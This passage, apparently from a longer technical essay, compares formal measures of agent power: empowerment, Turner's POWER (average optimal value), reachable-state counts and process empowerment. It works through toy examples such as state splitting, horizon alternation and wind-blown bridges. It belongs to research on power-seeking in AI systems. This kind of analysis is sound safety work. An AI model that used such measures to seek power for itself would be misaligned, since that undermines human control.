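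Rewiring the actions doesn't change the three scores either. If the first action now leads to B and the second to A, the agent still chooses between the same two outcomes, and max(r_B, r_A) equals max(r_A, r_B). The same is true in larger and noisy worlds. The optimal value at each state depends on the best available action, and permuting the actions leaves the set of available effects unchanged, so an optimal agent that replans gets the same value.

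An agent that keeps its old habits after the rewiring presses the button that used to lead to the better state and gets the smaller reward, which averages 1/3. Turner and colleagues allow for this with a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. They note that it seems wrong to say everyone has the power to win the lottery, even though some policy would have anyone pick the winning ticket. Like individual power, this version changes when the controls are scrambled and requires a model of the agent's mistakes.

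One example is a world with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. For a very patient agent with uniform rewards, the score is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows everything. The standard version gives 5/6 in all three cases.

### Splitting B into two copies

The three measures differ once we split a state, for example by replacing B with two copies, B₁ and B₂, each with its own independent reward. The effect depends on whether chance or the agent selects the copy.

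If chance selects the copy, the second action leads to each one half the time. The reading still identifies the action, so empowerment stays at 1 bit, but the number of reachable states rises to 3.

Average optimal value falls. The agent must choose between r_A and a gamble worth m = (r₁ + r₂)/2, the mean of the two copies' rewards. For a given m, averaging over r_A gives

average of max(r_A, m) = m × m + (1 − m²)/2 = (1 + m²)/2.

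The first term covers the cases in which r_A is below m and the agent takes the gamble, and the second covers those in which r_A is higher. The mean of m is 1/2 and its variance is 1/24, so the average of m² is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24. The score is therefore

(1 + 7/24)/2 = 31/48, or about 0.646.

With N copies, the average optimal value would be 5/8 + 1/(24N), which approaches 0.625 as N grows. Suppose another state in the same world offers a choice between two unsplit outcomes. The two states had the same average optimal value before the split, but afterward the state with unsplit outcomes has the higher value, while empowerment still scores them equally.

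If the agent can select the copy, it can bring about any of three outcomes. Empowerment is then log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, average optimal value is 3/4, and the number of reachable states is 3.

Empowerment returns to 1 bit if the sensor merges the copies. Average optimal value returns to 2/3 if the copies share one reward, because the agent then chooses between only two independent rewards. The count of reachable states returns to 2 only if the list of states merges the copies.

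| World | Empowerment (bits) | Average optimal value | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.667 | 2 |
| B split, chance selects the copy | 1 | 0.646 | 3 |
| B split, agent selects the copy | 1.585 | 0.750 | 3 |
| The same, with the copies merged in the sensor and sharing one reward | 1 | 0.667 | 3 |

The fall to 0.646 makes sense if the copies differ in something a goal could depend on. An agent that wants B₁ and gets B₂ half the time is less able to get what it wants. If the copies differ only in whether a lamp flickers, the fall comes from giving separate rewards to states that nobody would tell apart. Empowerment also requires a judgement about which differences matter, but only among differences that the agent can influence.

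Relative reachability also changes when B is split into two copies and chance selects which one the agent enters, because the measure weights every state equally. With the start as the baseline and delays ignored, moving to A or to B before the split gives up two of three states, for a penalty of 2/3. After the split, the agent at the start could reach B₁ and B₂ with probability 1/2 each. Moving to A then gives up the start and both half-chances, for a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5. Ending in B₁ gives up the start, A and the half-chance of B₂, for a penalty of 2.5/4, or 0.625. Moving to A now has the lower penalty, although the agent has the same control as before.

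### Who decides how many copies there are?

If the agent could choose among a million copies of B, its empowerment would be 19.93 bits and its average optimal value 0.999999. Critics of Turner's work used this kind of state splitting to argue that its conclusions depend on arbitrary modelling choices. One critic imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two histories lead to the same state, and average optimal value is equal everywhere. In the maze, a sensor that recorded past actions likewise made empowerment equal everywhere.

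Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* that the way an agent encodes its observations and actions, together with the dynamics of the world, determines the MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends on one screen, so it is false to claim that the encoding secretly has "5 googolplex" different states for that screen. If the claim were true, optimal players would tend to let the ghost catch them, since dying would give them so many choices.

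In the comments on an earlier post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a reader objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. The reader argued that if Pac-Man were encoded with three states (the start, death and a happy life ever after), staying alive would not count as seeking power either. Turner answered that there need not be one correct encoding, and that researchers who want to predict a particular agent's behavior can look up the encoding it uses.

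That is a good answer for a program whose code can be inspected, and it resembles the argument by Klyubin and colleagues that an agent's body determines its sensor. It is less helpful for comparing two agents with different encodings or measuring the power of people. Even with a fixed encoding, someone must still choose the reward distribution, including whether two distinguishable states should have independent rewards.

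### Turner's objections to empowerment

Renaming or duplicating actions doesn't change empowerment when it is computed as channel capacity. In 2019 Turner and colleagues dismissed empowerment as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", which is true of the common shortcut that gives every action equal weight but not of channel capacity. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner replaced this objection with another, that empowerment is "discontinuously sensitive to the arbitrary choice of horizon", the number of steps n after which the sensor is read.

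Turner and colleagues describe a world in which the score alternates between odd and even n, so it never settles on a value as n grows. A hall with two side rooms fits their description. From the hall the agent must enter one of the rooms, and from either room it must go back to the hall. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, for 1 bit. After an even number it is always in the hall, for 0 bits. Average optimal value has no such problem. The agent visits the better room, with an average reward of 2/3, at every odd step and the hall, with an average of 1/2, at every even step, which gives

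(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This approaches 7/12, or 0.583, as γ approaches 1.

The alternation disappears if the agent can also stay where it is, as in the maze, but many real systems have no such action. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* offers a more general remedy, a weighted sum of the scores for all horizons in which longer horizons get less weight. If the weights are proportional to 1, λ, λ², ... and sum to 1, the hall scores 1/(1 + λ) bits, which approaches half a bit as λ approaches 1. This replaces the choice of n with a choice of λ, just as average optimal value requires a choice of γ. Neither choice has to be arbitrary if the agent's discount rate is known.

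The horizon can sometimes be based on a time scale in the world being modeled. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) finds that a characteristic time scale can emerge from the dynamics of a linear control system. More often, the available computation limits the horizon. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions.

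In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon although one gives more control over the future, so discounting over horizons cannot distinguish them. The following two worlds fit their description. In both, the agent chooses a left or right black room, then moves to a left or right red room, where it stays. In the first world, each black room leads only to the red room on its own side. In the second, each black room leads to both red rooms. In both worlds, the agent can be in either of two rooms after one or more steps, so empowerment at the start is 1 bit at every horizon.

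Suppose the left black room and the right red room each have a reward of 1, and all other rooms have 0. In the second world the agent can collect both rewards, but in the first it has to give one up. Average optimal value reflects this. Its value in the second world is 2/3, because the agent can pick the better room of each colour. In the first world the agent must pick the side with the better combination,

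average of max over the two sides of [(1 − γ) × black reward + γ × red reward],

which is 37/60, or 0.617, when γ is 1/2. The gap closes as γ approaches 1, because a very patient agent hardly cares about the one step it spends in a black room.

Krakovna and colleagues raise an objection that applies to average optimal value too. If an agent destroys a plate of sushi on a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, some states become unreachable and others become reachable, and empowerment may stay the same. In miniature, suppose an agent that could reach A or B can now reach A or C instead. Its empowerment is still 1 bit and its average optimal value is still 2/3. A measure that ignores names cannot register which outcomes were lost. The two side-effect penalties can, because they compare the situations one state or one reward function at a time. For uniform rewards, the best attainable reward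 changes by

2 × 3/4 − 2/3 − 2/3 = 1/6

on average, even though its mean stays the same. (The difference between two numbers is twice the larger minus their sum, and the larger of the two maxima here is the best of all three rewards.) Registering such a loss is essential for a penalty on side effects. It is less clear that a measure of how much power someone has should do so.

### Scoring the whole path

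Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by computing the capacity from the agent's actions to its whole path through the world, for policies that always take the same action in the same state. This gives 1 bit in the world with tied rooms, where two paths are possible, and 2 bits in the world with independent choices, where there are four. In the hall, such a policy always picks the same side room, so the score is 1 bit at every horizon. Turner and colleagues still prefer average optimal value because it directly measures how well an agent can do in a world with rewards.

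*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines empowerment more generally, as the largest directed information from the actions in one stretch of time to the observations in another, where the agent may react to what it observes. If both stretches cover all the steps, this is the quantity Capdepuy used. This definition also gives 1 and 2 bits for the two worlds with coloured rooms. In the hall it gives one bit for every visit to a side room, so the score rises with the horizon and never falls.

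A sensor that records the whole path distinguishes more outcomes than one that records only the endpoint, so the score also includes more distinctions that may be useless. On the board of irrelevant switches, recording the whole path raised the score for working switches from 6 bits to 9.

### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, address a different weakness. Because ordinary n-step empowerment fixes the actions in advance, it underestimates the agent's control when something may push it off course. Process empowerment lets the agent choose each action in the light of what it has sensed so far:

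E = max I(S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ), with the maximum over all ways of reacting.

Here Sₜ is the reading after action Aₜ, and the starting state is given. The formula measures how much information the history of actions and readings provides about the final reading.

Their main example is a grid with a narrow strip on the left, a large open area on the right and a three-square bridge between them, with deadly water on both sides. At each step the agent moves as intended with probability 0.7, and otherwise the wind carries it to a random neighbouring square. Empowerment computed over fixed action sequences dips on the bridge because so many sequences end in the water, so an agent that moves towards higher scores would stay on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, since an agent that watches its position can correct for the wind. The average process empowerment over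 the grid is 2.49 nats, or 3.59 bits.

In another test, a simple program always steered an agent to the right along a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. Mixing in some moves towards higher empowerment took the agent around the obstacle. Both versions of empowerment worked without noise, but only process empowerment still worked once the chance of a random push reached 0.2.

Process empowerment does not, however, fix the problems in Turner and colleagues' examples. As Tiomkin and colleagues argue, an agent in a deterministic world learns nothing by looking, so process empowerment equals ordinary empowerment there. They found the same average for both measures when they removed the wind from the bridge. Process empowerment still alternates in the hall and gives both worlds with coloured rooms 1 bit. It scores only the final reading, although the agent uses the readings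 along the way.

It also loses an advantage that ordinary empowerment had when chance selected the copy of B. Over two steps in that world, the agent reaches A, B₁ or B₂ on the first step and stays there, so the first reading predicts the second perfectly. The score therefore equals the uncertainty about the final state. The agent maximises it by going to A a third of the time, which makes all three states equally likely and gives log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The agent can't control which copy of B it gets, but it sees the copy before the end, and the formula counts that information too.

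| World | Final reading, fixed sequence (bits) | Whole path, directed information (bits) | Process empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, two steps | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall, three steps | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tied rooms, two steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent rooms, two steps | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B split, chance selects the copy, two steps | 1 | 1 | 1.585 |

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their score includes the influence of noise that the agent only observes. They describe a version that would count only the effect of the actions, but they do not yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it. In the last row, directed information to the whole path is 1 bit, because the agent's action determines only whether it ends in A or in one of the copies, and the second reading adds nothing once the first is known.
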